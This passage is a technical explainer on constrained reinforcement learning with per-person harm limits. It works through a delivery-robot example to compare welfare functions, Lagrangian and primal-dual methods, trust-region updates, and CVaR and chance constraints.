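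W_p = ( (V_1^p + … + V_g^p) / g )^(1/p).

At p = 1, W_p is the ordinary average. As p falls, low values count for more. The limit p = 0 gives the geometric mean. As p goes to minus infinity, W_p becomes the value of the worst-off beneficiary, which gives the maximin rule. A second family, Gini welfare, weights beneficiaries by rank, with the largest weights on the worst off.

To apply this to the robot, we count its operator as a beneficiary whose value is the reward. If only Ana and Ben counted, maximin would choose route C however large the rewards on the other routes were. If Ana and Ben each have a daily value of 8 when left alone, the values are 2 + 8a + 6b for the operator, 8 − 4a for Ana and 8 − 4b for Ben.

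| Rule | Share of A, B, C | Reward | Loss to Ana | Loss to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits of 1 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Limit of 2 on the total | 50%, 0%, 50% | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Common weight below 2 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Common weight above 2 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the three values | 100%, 0%, 0% | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 73%, 27%, 0% | 9.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
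| Maximin | 33%, 33%, 33% | 6.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Maximin comes closest to separate limits here, but only because Ana and Ben have values of 8 when left alone. If those values were 20, the operator would be the worst off under every policy, so the robot would take route A every day and Ana would lose 4. If Ana's value were 1 when left alone, the robot would never take route A, however much the operator would gain from it. Cousins and colleagues raise this last problem, that maximin may cater exclusively to people who are difficult or impossible to satisfy. A limit on Ana's loss does not depend on how well off she is otherwise, or on how well off she is compared with the operator.

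Maximin also makes one person's treatment depend on another's luck. In one of Cousins and colleagues' examples, each step gives 1 point to one of two beneficiaries, but the first beneficiary starts with a bonus. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of 2, the best policy gives the first beneficiary the point only 39% of the time from then on, so that both end up with 5.5. This may well seem fairer than ignoring the bonus, as separate limits do unless the designer builds it into the cost functions.

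Maximising a welfare function can also require randomising. If the two beneficiaries start level, the only memoryless policy that maximises the minimum favours each half the time. Policy iteration, a standard method that repeatedly switches to whatever looks best given the current policy's values, can fail to find this policy. It can instead alternate between always favouring the first beneficiary and always favouring the second. Cousins and colleagues show that convex optimisation over occupancy measures solves the problem efficiently if the welfare function is concave.

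This relies on applying the welfare function to expected values. If a designer applies it to the totals people actually receive, the best action can depend on what each person has received so far, as *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for Gini welfare. The agent then has to keep a running total for each person.

A single welfare score or inequality index also cannot show who bears the burden. If Ana and Ben swapped outcomes, their Gini coefficient would stay the same. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Beyond Scalar Welfare* and propose a constraint instead. They measure how far each agent's outcome falls outside a tolerance band around the mean, then limit how much of this excess would have to move between agents for every agent to have the same amount.

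In two cooperative games, this reduced their measure of inequity without lowering the team's total return much. But the measure counts distances above and below the mean the same way, and two people are always equally far from their mean. With only Ana and Ben, it would be zero even if Ana lost 4 every day and Ben lost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues suggest treating outcomes above and below the mean separately where the direction matters.

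Impact penalties can hide the victim in a similar way. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue a range of goals. If each goal belongs to one stakeholder, the penalty for action a is

(β/n) Σ_i | Q_i(s,a) − Q_i(s,no action) |,

where n is the number of stakeholders, Q_i is the value the agent could still achieve for stakeholder i, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The absolute value prevents a gain for Ben from cancelling a loss for Ana, since both count as changes. But the average is still a weighted sum with a common weight, and it shrinks as more people join. Suppose route A reduces what the robot could do for Ana by 4 and affects nobody else. With two stakeholders, β has to exceed 4 before the robot prefers route C to route A. With 1,000 stakeholders, it has to exceed 2,000.

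### Harm below the limit

A limit gives the agent no reason to cause less harm than the limit allows. Suppose the robot serves 1,000 people, each with a limit of 1, and must choose between route C and a new route that has a reward of 2.01 and causes each person a loss of exactly 1. Under separate limits, it will take the new route, imposing a total loss of 1,000 a day for an extra 0.01 in reward. Even a tiny common weight on harm would prevent this.

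This is a good reason to use weights as well as limits. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes such a combination, called harm-bounded alignment, which maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare while keeping each person's welfare from falling below a floor. At the solution, person n has an effective weight of w_n + η_n, where w_n is their ordinary weight and η_n is positive only if they would otherwise fall below their floor.

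Adding a common weight of 1.75 to the separate limits in the original delivery example gives route A a score of 3, route B a score of 1 and route C a score of 2. The robot therefore stops taking B and takes A as often as Ana's limit allows. It earns 4, Ana loses 1 and Ben loses nothing. Ana's effective weight is 2, of which 0.25 comes from her limit. Ben no longer needs his limit because the common weight already protects him.

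*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the safety limits as hard constraints. Among the policies that meet them, it balances the remaining objectives with a smoothed min-max rule, which concentrates on whichever objective is furthest from its target. A designer could treat milder harms as objectives to be balanced and keep the hard limits for serious ones.

### Large gains and small excesses

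Limits on expected losses are less rigid than they may seem, because a robot that can randomise gives up only a small part of the gain when a route slightly exceeds a limit. Suppose route A earned 1,000 and caused Ana a loss of 1.01, which is 0.01 over her limit. A deterministic robot would refuse route A and earn 2 from route C, which would be absurd for such a small excess. A robot that can randomise would take route A on 99% of days and earn about 990.

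The objection is stronger against a limit of zero. If route A had a one-in-a-million chance of harming Ana, a zero limit would rule it out however much it earned, and randomising wouldn't help. A small positive limit avoids this. The designer can also work out how much a limit reduces the robot's earnings before committing to it. In the original example, raising Ana's limit from 1 to 1.1 would earn the robot another 0.2 a day.

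Per-person limits still sacrifice some reward. People who want these limits largely intend this, because they think some losses to Ana are unacceptable however much the operator gains.

### Choosing the limits

Someone has to decide whether Ana may lose 1 or 2, because the mathematics doesn't determine the limit. Weights also have to be chosen, and they are harder to set. As Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out, the right weights depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer often doesn't know. They also depend on the rewards. If route A's reward rises from 10 to 12, the robot takes route A every day under the weights of 2 and 1.5. With separate limits, the policy stays the same and Ana still loses 1.

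The designer can't leave the choice to the robot either. If the designer fixes only the total, 2, and lets the robot divide it between Ana and Ben to maximize reward, the robot gives Ana a limit of 2 and Ben a limit of 0. The result is the same as with a single limit on the total, so the designer needs to justify the division by something other than reward.

Cousins and colleagues argue that society, government, the affected groups and political philosophers should ideally agree on what fairness means, rather than have algorithm designers dictate it. They are also wary of starting from an existing policy, which is a reason not to set each person's limit at what they lose now.

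Someone also has to decide who gets a limit. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, describe a power plant that has to cut off whole neighbourhoods when demand exceeds supply. A limit on each neighbourhood's expected outages would stop the plant from always cutting off the same one. But Nashed and colleagues note that if the model uses fewer, larger neighbourhoods, some people may lose power unnecessarily because the plant can't cut off smaller areas. A limit on a neighbourhood's average loss also does little to protect a single household that depends on a medical device.

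## Lagrangian and primal-dual methods

The linear program needs known transition probabilities and a variable for every state-action pair, so it suits small problems. For larger ones, designers usually turn the limits into penalties, train the agent on the penalised reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning method, and adjust the penalties according to how much harm the agent causes. But no fixed penalties make the delivery robot prefer the right split between its three routes, so the difficulty is getting a usable policy from penalties that keep changing.

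### A price on each person's loss

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the limits into one score:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ_i λ_i ( J_i(π) − b_i ), with λ_i ≥ 0 for every protected person i.

The Lagrange multiplier λ_i is a price. The agent pays λ_i in reward for each unit by which person i's loss exceeds the limit, and earns λ_i for each unit of slack. Once the prices are fixed, the limits only add a constant, so the best policy is the one that maximises the penalised reward

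r_λ(s,a) = r(s,a) − Σ_i λ_i c_i(s,a),

which is an ordinary MDP without constraints.

Let d(λ) be the highest score that any policy can reach with nonnegative multipliers λ. A policy that meets every limit scores at least its own reward, because it has no excess harm to penalize. So d(λ) is an upper bound on the best feasible reward for every λ. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that minimize this bound.

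For the robot, with daily amounts and prices λ_A for Ana and λ_B for Ben,

d(λ) = max( 10 − 4λ_A, 8 − 4λ_B, 2 ) + λ_A + λ_B.

With both multipliers at zero, the upper bound is 10. With multipliers of 2 and 1.5, every route earns 2 after penalties, and the bound falls to 2 + 2×1 + 1.5×1 = 5.5. No feasible policy can earn more than this. The linear program's policy meets both limits and earns 5.5, so it is optimal.

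Ana's multiplier of 2 is also the rate at which the robot's reward would rise as her limit was loosened. That rate holds until her limit reaches 3, when the robot stops taking route C altogether. Above 3, each extra day on route A replaces a day on route B. Ana's multiplier drops to 0.5, and Ben's drops to zero because his loss is now below his limit.

Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a large Lagrange multiplier at the solution means the agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the corresponding loss. The multiplier doesn't measure how badly the person is hurt. If route A's reward rose from 10 to 12, the multiplier on Ana's loss would rise to 2.5, though nothing would have changed for her.

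### Strong duality

For the robot, the lowest upper bound equals the best feasible reward. This property is called strong duality. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that it holds for CMDPs if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy gives every protected person positive slack. This needed proof because strong duality often fails in problems that are not convex, and reward and losses are not linear in the policy. The positive slack requirement is Slater's condition, and the largest slack that a policy can give everyone at once is the Slater constant, ζ. Route C gives Ana and Ben a slack of 1 each, so the robot has ζ = 1.

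The proof considers how the best reward changes with the limits. Write P(b) for the best reward under limits b = (b_1, …, b_K).

1. P is concave. Suppose Ben's limit stays at 1 while Ana's is either 1 or 5. The best rewards are 5.5 and 10. By tossing a coin at the start between the two best policies, the robot earns 7.75 on average and causes Ana an expected loss of at most 3. The best reward under a limit of 3 must therefore be at least 7.75 (it is 9.5). The same coin toss works in any CMDP, because the average of two occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy.
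2. A concave function lies on or below its tangents. If the λ_i are the slopes of a tangent at b, then P(b′) ≤ P(b) + Σ_i λ_i (b′_i − b_i) for any other limits b′.
3. Take any policy π and let b′ be the losses it causes. The policy is feasible under those limits, so J_r(π) ≤ P(b′). Combining this with step 2 gives J_r(π) − Σ_i λ_i (J_i(π) − b_i) ≤ P(b).
4. The left-hand side is L(π, λ). At these prices no policy scores above P(b), so the upper bound comes down to the best feasible reward.

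Slater's condition guarantees finite Lagrange multipliers. With finitely many states and actions, strong duality follows from linear programming theory without Slater's condition, as long as the problem is feasible. The proof by Paternain and colleagues also covers continuous states and actions.

If the robot cannot randomise, step 1 fails. The best deterministic policy within the limits earns 2, but the lowest upper bound is still 5.5, so the gap is 3.5.

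The Slater constant also limits how high the prices can go. Let π̄ be a policy that gives everyone a slack of at least ζ. It cannot score above P(b) at the optimal prices, so

Σ_i λ_i ≤ ( P(b) − J_r(π̄) ) / ζ.

For the robot, the right-hand side is (5.5 − 2)/1 = 3.5, which equals the sum of the two multipliers. If ζ is small, the multipliers can be very large, and if no policy can meet the limits, the algorithms below increase them without bound.

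Strong duality can also fail when the transition probabilities are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a probability can lie anywhere in a range, and shows that the duality gap disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. This is probably because a memoryless policy that matches a coin toss between two policies under one set of probabilities may not match it under another.

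### What a neural policy loses

A neural network cannot represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues use ε to bound the error, meaning that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters gives action probabilities that differ from the policy's by at most ε in total in every state. These differences can accumulate because a different action today can lead to different states tomorrow, so the occupancy measure can shift by up to ε/(1−γ).

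Suppose daily rewards are at most B_0 in size and daily costs at most B. If D_θ is the lowest upper bound when only the network's policies are available, then in daily averages

P(b) − ( B_0 + B Σ_i λ_i ) ε/(1−γ) ≤ D_θ ≤ P(b),

where the λ_i are the optimal prices after tightening every limit by Bε/(1−γ). Paternain and colleagues state this bound for discounted totals, but their own estimate of the shift in occupancy implies another factor of 1/(1−γ) in that case.

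The paper's conclusion that there is "almost no price to pay" for using a network depends on how accurate the network is. With the robot's numbers and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.24 a day if ε is 0.0001. If ε is 0.01, the limits would have to be tightened by 4, which is impossible when they are only 1, so the bound gives no information.

The theorem also doesn't cover many common networks, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, because these networks output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution over actions. Suppose a drone must pass a tower on some flights to the left, over Ana's garden, and on others to the right, over Ben's. A normal distribution over headings has a single peak, so a policy that balances the two sides would aim most flights at the tower.

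In their experiment, an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap vanished when they computed the best policy exactly for each set of Lagrange multipliers. The gap grew when they forced the agent to treat neighbouring squares alike, and with the coarsest grouping the agent never learned to reach the goal.

### Adjusting the prices

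The basic algorithm, dual descent, finds the prices by trial and error:

1. Set every price λ_i to zero.
2. Find the policy that maximises the penalised reward at the current prices.
3. Measure the loss J_i that this policy causes each person.
4. Change each price to max( 0, λ_i + η (J_i − b_i) ), where η is the step size.
5. Go back to step 2.

The slope of d(λ) in the direction of λ_i is b_i − J_i, so step 4 moves the multipliers λ downhill on d. Because d is convex, every local minimum is a global minimum. Solving a whole MDP in every round takes a lot of computation, so many primal-dual methods only improve the policy a little in step 2 before changing the multipliers.

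The same update can replace a hand-tuned penalty weight. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) uses it to train agents that withstand small errors in their sensor inputs. Earlier methods added a robustness penalty with a fixed weight, which is equivalent to keeping the multiplier constant.

Here are the first eight rounds for the robot, with a step size of 0.5 and ties going to route C.

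| Round | Prices (Ana, Ben) | Scores of A, B, C | Route | New prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 10, 8, 2 | A | 1.5, 0 |
| 2 | 1.5, 0 | 4, 8, 2 | B | 1, 1.5 |
| 3 | 1, 1.5 | 6, 2, 2 | A | 2.5, 1 |
| 4 | 2.5, 1 | 0, 4, 2 | B | 2, 2.5 |
| 5 | 2, 2.5 | 2, −2, 2 | C | 1.5, 2 |
| 6 | 1.5, 2 | 4, 0, 2 | A | 3, 1.5 |
| 7 | 3, 1.5 | −2, 2, 2 | C | 2.5, 1 |
| 8 | 2.5, 1 | 0, 4, 2 | B | 2, 2.5 |

In each of the first four rounds, the robot causes either Ana or Ben a loss of 4, four times the limit. The multipliers have the same values after round 8 as after round 4, so the robot repeats C, A, C, B forever and the algorithm never selects the policy the designer wants.

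However, each cycle contains one day of A, one of B and two of C, which are the shares in the optimal policy, so the long-run average is correct. After 100 rounds, Ana and Ben have each lost an average of 1.04 per round and the robot has earned 5.64. After 1,000 rounds, the figures are 1.004 and 5.514. Different tie-breaking changes the order of the routes but not their shares.

This works because each multiplier accumulates past violations. Summing step 4 over T rounds shows that person i's average excess is at most λ_i/(ηT), where λ_i is the latest multiplier. As long as the multipliers stay bounded, the average excess shrinks towards zero as T grows. A smaller step size keeps the multipliers closer to 2 and 1.5, but the robot still takes a single route in every round.

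Kushwaha and colleagues present this alternation as converging to the CMDP's solution under strong duality. In the robot's case, the average converges to that solution but the policies do not. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues warn that one generally cannot stop such a method at some round and use its current policy. Gradual policy updates can make the swings worse. In their monitoring example, the Lagrange multiplier reached the level at about round 382,000 where the agent should have changed its behaviour, but the policy did not change until about round 390,000. The multiplier kept rising in between, which made the temporary violations larger.

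### Averaging the policies

One solution is to keep every policy and deploy the average. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári, 2022) does this for problems with a single limit. Its algorithm follows the steps above, except that it caps the Lagrange multiplier at a level U above its optimal value and rounds it to a grid. The averaged policy earns within ε of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most ε. For a given cap, the number of rounds grows as 1/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many rounds. A designer who cannot accept any violation can set a slightly tighter limit.

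To use the average, the agent chooses one of the stored policies at random and follows it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing the policies takes a lot of memory and that the guarantee holds only on average over the random choice. If the robot chooses only once, Ana again risks being harmed every day.

In a small problem, the designer can avoid this by averaging the occupancy measures and converting the result into a single memoryless policy with the division rule from the first section. This is much harder with neural networks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the designer has to average the policies rather than their parameters, and that finding one network to represent that average is itself difficult.

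### Slack that hides violations

An average can look acceptable because slack in some policies cancels violations in others. In each of the robot's four-round cycles, Ana's loss minus her limit is −1, 3, −1 and −1. These sum to zero, although she loses four times her limit in the second round.

Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two ways of adding up violations during learning:

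- weak regret, Σ_k ( J_i(π_k) − b_i ), which lets slack cancel violations;
- strong regret, Σ_k max( 0, J_i(π_k) − b_i ), which counts only violations.

In the robot's cycle, Ana's weak regret stays level while her strong regret rises by 3 every four rounds. Earlier guarantees for primal-dual methods covered only weak regret. This limitation matters less if the robot learns entirely in a simulator than if it learns on real streets, where driving too cautiously on Tuesday doesn't undo a crash on Monday.

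The same cancellation can happen in a finished average. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, develop algorithms that return a probability distribution over policies, and they warn that any one of those policies might badly violate the limits. They propose constraining only the positive part of the excess, so that slack earns no credit. This works only if the positive part comes before the averaging. Compare

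max( 0, E_π[ J_i(π) ] − b_i ) ≤ 0 with E_π[ max( 0, J_i(π) − b_i ) ] ≤ 0,

where E_π averages over the policies in the mixture. The constraint on the left is the original limit in another form, and it is the one that Eaton and colleagues write out in their appendix, where they note that it allows the same mixtures as before. The constraint on the right requires every policy in the mixture to meet person i's limit.

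Under the right-hand constraint, the robot can no longer make a single random draw among "always A", "always B" and "always C", because the first two policies each violate a limit. Such a draw could send it past Ana's house for good. The robot can still draw a new route every morning, since that policy's expected losses are exactly 1.

The positive part also removes the ties that make fixed prices useless. Suppose the robot maximises

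J_r(π) − w_A max( 0, J_A(π) − 1 ) − w_B max( 0, J_B(π) − 1 ),

with J_A and J_B the daily losses of Ana and Ben. If w_A is above 2 and w_B above 1.5, the unique best policy is the quarter, quarter, half split. Going over a limit costs more than it earns, and staying below one gives up reward for nothing. Unfortunately, this score is not a sum of daily rewards, because the cost of another day on route A depends on how often the robot takes it overall. An ordinary MDP solver cannot maximise it directly. A learner has to estimate each person's expected loss first, and in the version by Eaton and colleagues this takes a fresh batch of runs in every round.

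### Making the last policy converge

A second solution changes the score so that the policies themselves settle down. Müller and colleagues use the regularised Lagrangian

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ ( H(π) + ½ Σ_i λ_i² ),

where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and τ sets the strength of the regularisation. The entropy term gives the agent a small bonus for randomising, so there is now a single best policy at any given prices. The squared term pulls the prices towards zero, which damps their swings.

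With only the entropy term added, the robot's best response is to choose each route with probability proportional to exp(score/τ). With τ = 1 and a step size of 0.25, the multipliers settle at about 2.17 and 1.67, slightly above their original values, and the robot takes A and B a quarter of the time each and C half the time. By the twelfth round, it is already close, taking A and B 26% of the time each.

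The robot still causes harm in the early rounds. Ana's multiplier rises only when her loss exceeds her limit, by 0.25 per unit of excess, so reaching 2.17 takes a net excess of about 8.7. A designer can reduce this harm by starting with high multipliers, so that the robot begins on route C, but the robot will then collect less reward while the multipliers come down.

Adding the squared term changes the price update to

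λ_i ← max( 0, (1 − ητ) λ_i + η (J_i − b_i) ).

If a positive multiplier λ_i stops changing, person i's loss must exceed their limit by τλ_i. With τ = 0.1, Ana's loss would settle at about 1.2 and Ben's at 1.15, so the designer has to make τ small or tighten the limits to compensate. A smaller τ generally requires smaller steps and therefore more rounds.

Müller and colleagues proved that the last policy converges with any number of limits. According to the overview in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025), several related methods have a guarantee for only one limit, so their guarantees don't apply when Ana and Ben each need their own. Müller and colleagues also built an algorithm for an unknown environment whose strong regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Its average violation per episode therefore goes to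 zero, even when episodes under a limit don't offset episodes over it. The unregularised methods did not achieve this in simple test environments.

The guaranteed convergence rate is slow, however. Lu and colleagues compare methods by how the number of policy-gradient evaluations grows as the permitted error ε shrinks. For the method of Müller and colleagues, it grows as 1/ε¹⁰, so halving the error could take about 1,000 times as many evaluations. Lu and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε³·⁵, or about 11 times as many, with a method that solves carefully for the first policy and then updates the policy once per change in the Lagrange multiplier. With n policy updates per multiplier change, the exponent is 2 + 3/2ⁿ, so three updates lower the factor to about 5. These are proven upper bounds, and actual training may be faster.

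Their guarantee also doesn't require the common assumption that the agent has some chance of starting in every state. A delivery robot that always starts from its depot would violate that assumption. In a test on a constrained problem with one state and two actions, an older primal-dual method kept oscillating, while theirs converged to a policy that satisfied the constraint.

### Prices as part of the state

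Calvo-Fullana and colleagues let the multipliers keep swinging and make use of the swings. They include the current multipliers in the state, so the agent learns a policy π(a|s,λ) that does well at any multipliers it might face. During training, the multipliers are random inputs and the reward is the penalised reward at those values. Once deployed, the agent starts with the multipliers at zero and keeps adjusting them with step 4, according to the losses it causes.

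The robot uses the table above as its timetable, following A, B, A, B and then repeating C, A, C, B. Ana loses exactly 104 over the first 100 days, whereas her total would vary if the robot drew its choice at random each day. Her running total never exceeds what her limit allows by more than 6, because the excess equals the multiplier on her limit divided by the step size, and that multiplier never goes above 3.

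The general theorem also guarantees that, if some policy gives everyone positive slack, the long-run average of each person's realised losses meets the limit with probability 1. The reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size. The algorithm fails to find the best memoryless policy, but the memory held in the Lagrange multipliers makes up for this.

A long-run guarantee does not ensure that a discounted limit is met, because discounting gives early losses more weight. At γ = 0.99, the robot's timetable gives Ana a discounted daily loss of about 1.045, slightly over her limit, because the robot takes route A on two of the first four days. Starting with higher Lagrange multipliers would keep her loss within the limit.

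Keeping Lagrange multipliers from falling below zero also protects people. Suppose Ana goes away for a year and suffers no harm. Her multiplier falls to zero within a few days and stays there, so the robot cannot use the year without harm to offset extra harm to her when she returns.

In a larger test, an agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 test runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements. Applying the method to people would require the agent to observe each person's losses for as long as it operates. If Ana's losses go unrecorded, the multiplier on her harm limit drops to zero and the robot gives no weight to harming her.

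### PID control of the prices

Müller and colleagues cite Stooke and colleagues (2020) for evidence that multipliers oscillate in practice. Stooke and colleagues treat the problem as one of control engineering and set the prices with a PID controller, which responds to an error in three ways: in proportion to its current size, to its accumulated total (the integral) and to its rate of change (the derivative). The standard update uses only the accumulated total. With all three terms, and e_i = J_i − b_i for the current excess, the price is

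λ_i = max( 0, k_P e_i + k_I × accumulated e_i + k_D × recent rise in J_i ).

The robot shows why the integral alone causes trouble. Suppose it changes its share of route A gradually, at a speed proportional to the difference between Ana's price and 2. Away from the edges, where a share reaches zero or a price does, her excess loss e and price λ_A then follow

de/dt = −k (λ_A − 2) and dλ_A/dt = η e,

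for some constant k. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives d²e/dt² = −kη e, the equation of a frictionless spring. Ana's loss swings above and below her limit indefinitely. The price is still too low when her loss first reaches the limit on the way up, and still too high when it comes back down.

Adding k_P e to the multiplier adds −k k_P de/dt to the right-hand side, which acts like friction, so the swings die out. The derivative term raises the multiplier while Ana's loss is growing, even before it reaches her limit. This can reduce harm during training earlier than the integral term can, since the integral term raises the multiplier only after a violation.

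PID control helps only if the policy changes gradually. If the robot always switches to the best route under the current multipliers, it will take one route at a time however the designer sets them. The three gains also need tuning, and values that work for Ana may be too strong or too weak for Ben if their losses respond to the policy at different speeds.

### Trust regions

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, does without prices that build up from one round to the next. It makes small changes to the policy and checks each person's limit before every change. Let A_r(s,a) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much more reward the agent expects from taking it than from following its current policy π_k, and let A_i(s,a) be the same quantity for person i's cost. Each update chooses π to

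- maximise E[ A_r(s,a) ],
- subject to J_i(π_k) + E[ A_i(s,a) ]/(1−γ) ≤ b_i for every person i,
- and D(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

The averages are taken over the states the current policy visits and the actions the new policy would take. D measures the distance between the two policies, and δ sets the size of the trust region, within which the predictions should be reliable.

Suppose the robot starts by taking route C every day and can change its route on at most 10% of days per update. It shifts days to route A until Ana's loss reaches 1, and then to route B until Ben's does. It reaches the optimal policy after five updates without violating either limit. Under dual descent, it violated a limit in each of the first four rounds and never reached that policy.

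The predictions are exact here because the robot's problem has only one state. Otherwise, a new policy also changes which states the agent visits, and the cost prediction ignores this. Andam and colleagues restate a general bound on the error,

( 2γ ε_i/(1−γ)² ) × the average total variation distance between the two policies,

where ε_i is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, the distance is at most √(δ/2). At γ = 0.99, with ε_i = 1 and δ = 0.01, a single update could then push a person's discounted loss about 1,400 over the limit, or 14 a day. Actual errors are usually far smaller than this worst case, but the bound is too loose to assure Ana that her limit of 1 will hold.

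CPO also needs to start from a policy within the limits, or have a way of reaching one. If the robot started by taking route A every day, changing its route on 10% of days could not bring Ana's loss below her limit, so the constrained update would have no solution. The usual remedy is to ignore reward and reduce the loss until the limit is met, which would take the robot eight updates. If several people's limits are violated at once, reducing one person's loss may increase another's, and such conflicts become more of a problem as the number of protected people grows.

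## Limits on the chance and severity of large losses

Under average limits, the robot keeps Ana's expected loss at 1 by causing her a loss of 4 on a quarter of all days. A loss of exactly 1 every day would have the same average. If the designer cares about the difference, the limit has to apply to the distribution of Ana's loss, not only to its average.

From here on, L_i is the loss that person i actually suffers in one episode. It is random, and its average is J_i from earlier sections. For the robot, an episode is one day unless stated otherwise.

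### Chance constraints, value at risk and CVaR

A chance constraint caps the probability that a person's loss exceeds a stated level:

Pr( L_i > b_i ) ≤ δ_i.

One can express the same limit through the value at risk (VaR), which is the loss that a person exceeds in at most a fraction α of episodes:

VaR_α(L_i) = the smallest z for which Pr( L_i ≤ z ) ≥ 1 − α.

Requiring VaR_α(L_i) ≤ b_i is the same as capping the chance of a loss above b_i at α. Here α is the tail fraction, so a small α means a strict limit. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) uses α for the confidence level instead, so α = 95% there corresponds to α = 5% here.

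The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of episodes. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that it is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

CVaR_α(L_i) = the minimum over t of t + E[ max(0, L_i − t) ]/α.

The number t is a guess at where the tail begins, and the best guess is the value at risk.

Suppose the robot takes route A with probability a, which is at most 10%, and let α be 10%. For t between 0 and 4, the expression is

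t + a(4 − t)/0.1 = 40a + (1 − 10a)t.

The coefficient of t isn't negative, so the best t is 0 and Ana's CVaR is 40a. A CVaR limit of 1 therefore allows route A on at most 2.5% of days. If a is above 10%, every day in the worst tenth has a loss of 4, so her CVaR is 4. The same calculation applies to Ben and route B.

| Limit for each person | Share of A and of B | Reward | Ana's average loss | Ana's 10% CVaR |
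|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss of at most 1 | 25% each | 5.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Loss above 1 on at most 10% of days | 10% each | 3.4 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 10% CVaR of at most 1 | 2.5% each | 2.35 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Never a loss above 1 | 0% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A person's CVaR is never below their average loss or their value at risk, so a CVaR limit of 1 also enforces the first two limits in the table. With α at 100%, CVaR is the average loss. As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss, and the robot ends up on route C every day. The last row resembles what Kushwaha and colleagues call an instantaneous constraint, which must hold at every step.

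### Severity

A chance constraint ignores how far a loss exceeds the stated level. If route A caused Ana a loss of 400 instead of 4, the robot could still take it on 10% of days. The average limit would allow it on only 0.25% of days, and the CVaR limit on 0.025%. A chance constraint is also sensitive to the chosen level. With the original loss of 4, if the designer capped the chance of a loss above 4, the robot could take route A every day, because a loss of exactly 4 does not exceed the level.

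Over longer episodes, a chance constraint can make the worst outcomes much worse. Suppose Ben and route B are ignored, an episode is a week of seven deliveries, and Ana's weekly loss may exceed 4 in at most 10% of weeks. The best policy takes route A once a week in 90% of weeks, on average, and every day in the other 10%. Once Ana's loss exceeds 4, more trips that week cannot raise the probability of a violation, so the constraint no longer limits the robot's use of route A. The policy earns 26.8 a week, and Ana loses 28 in the weeks when the robot takes route A every day.

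A 10% CVaR limit of 4 prevents this. It also keeps her average weekly loss at or below 4, so the robot can take route A at most once a week on average. Taking it exactly once every week meets the limit and earns 22.

Chow and colleagues note another weakness of the value at risk. It isn't what financial theorists call a coherent risk measure, because the value at risk of a total can exceed the sum of the separate values. With routes A and B at 10% each, Ana and Ben both have a 10% value at risk of zero, since each goes unharmed on 90% of days. But one or the other loses 4 on 20% of days, so the value at risk of their combined loss is 4. Adding up the individual figures would wrongly suggest that there was no risk. CVaR avoids this problem because the CVaR of a total is at most the sum of the separate CVaRs.

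### Individual risk and the risk that anyone is harmed

A designer might instead cap the probability that anyone at all suffers a loss above their limit. This is a joint chance constraint:

Pr( L_i ≤ b_i for every person i ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The difference grows with the number of people. If the robot can harm only Ana or Ben, individual caps of 10% let it harm someone on up to 20% of days. With ten people on ten different routes, it could harm someone every day without exceeding anyone's cap.

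Designers usually enforce a joint cap by splitting it into individual caps. By Boole's inequality (the union bound), the probability that at least one person's loss exceeds their limit is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. If the individual caps add up to 10%, the joint probability is at most 10%. *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) reports that designers typically split the cap equally, because treating the individual caps as decision variables usually makes the problem intractable.

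For the robot, an equal split allows routes A and B on 5% of days each, and the reward is 2.7. The best policy under the joint cap alone takes route A on 10% of days and never takes route B. It earns 2.8 but puts all the risk on Ana.

*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) treats the division of risk as a resource allocation problem, in which the planner divides a fixed total risk among the constraints in whatever way most improves the objective. This makes sense when the constraints are walls that a single vehicle might hit, but when each constraint protects a different person, the planner can concentrate the risk on a few people, as it can under a single limit on total harm.

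The designer can cap both each person's probability of harm and the joint probability. If these caps are 7% and 10%, respectively, the robot takes route A on 7% of days and route B on 3%, and earns 2.74.

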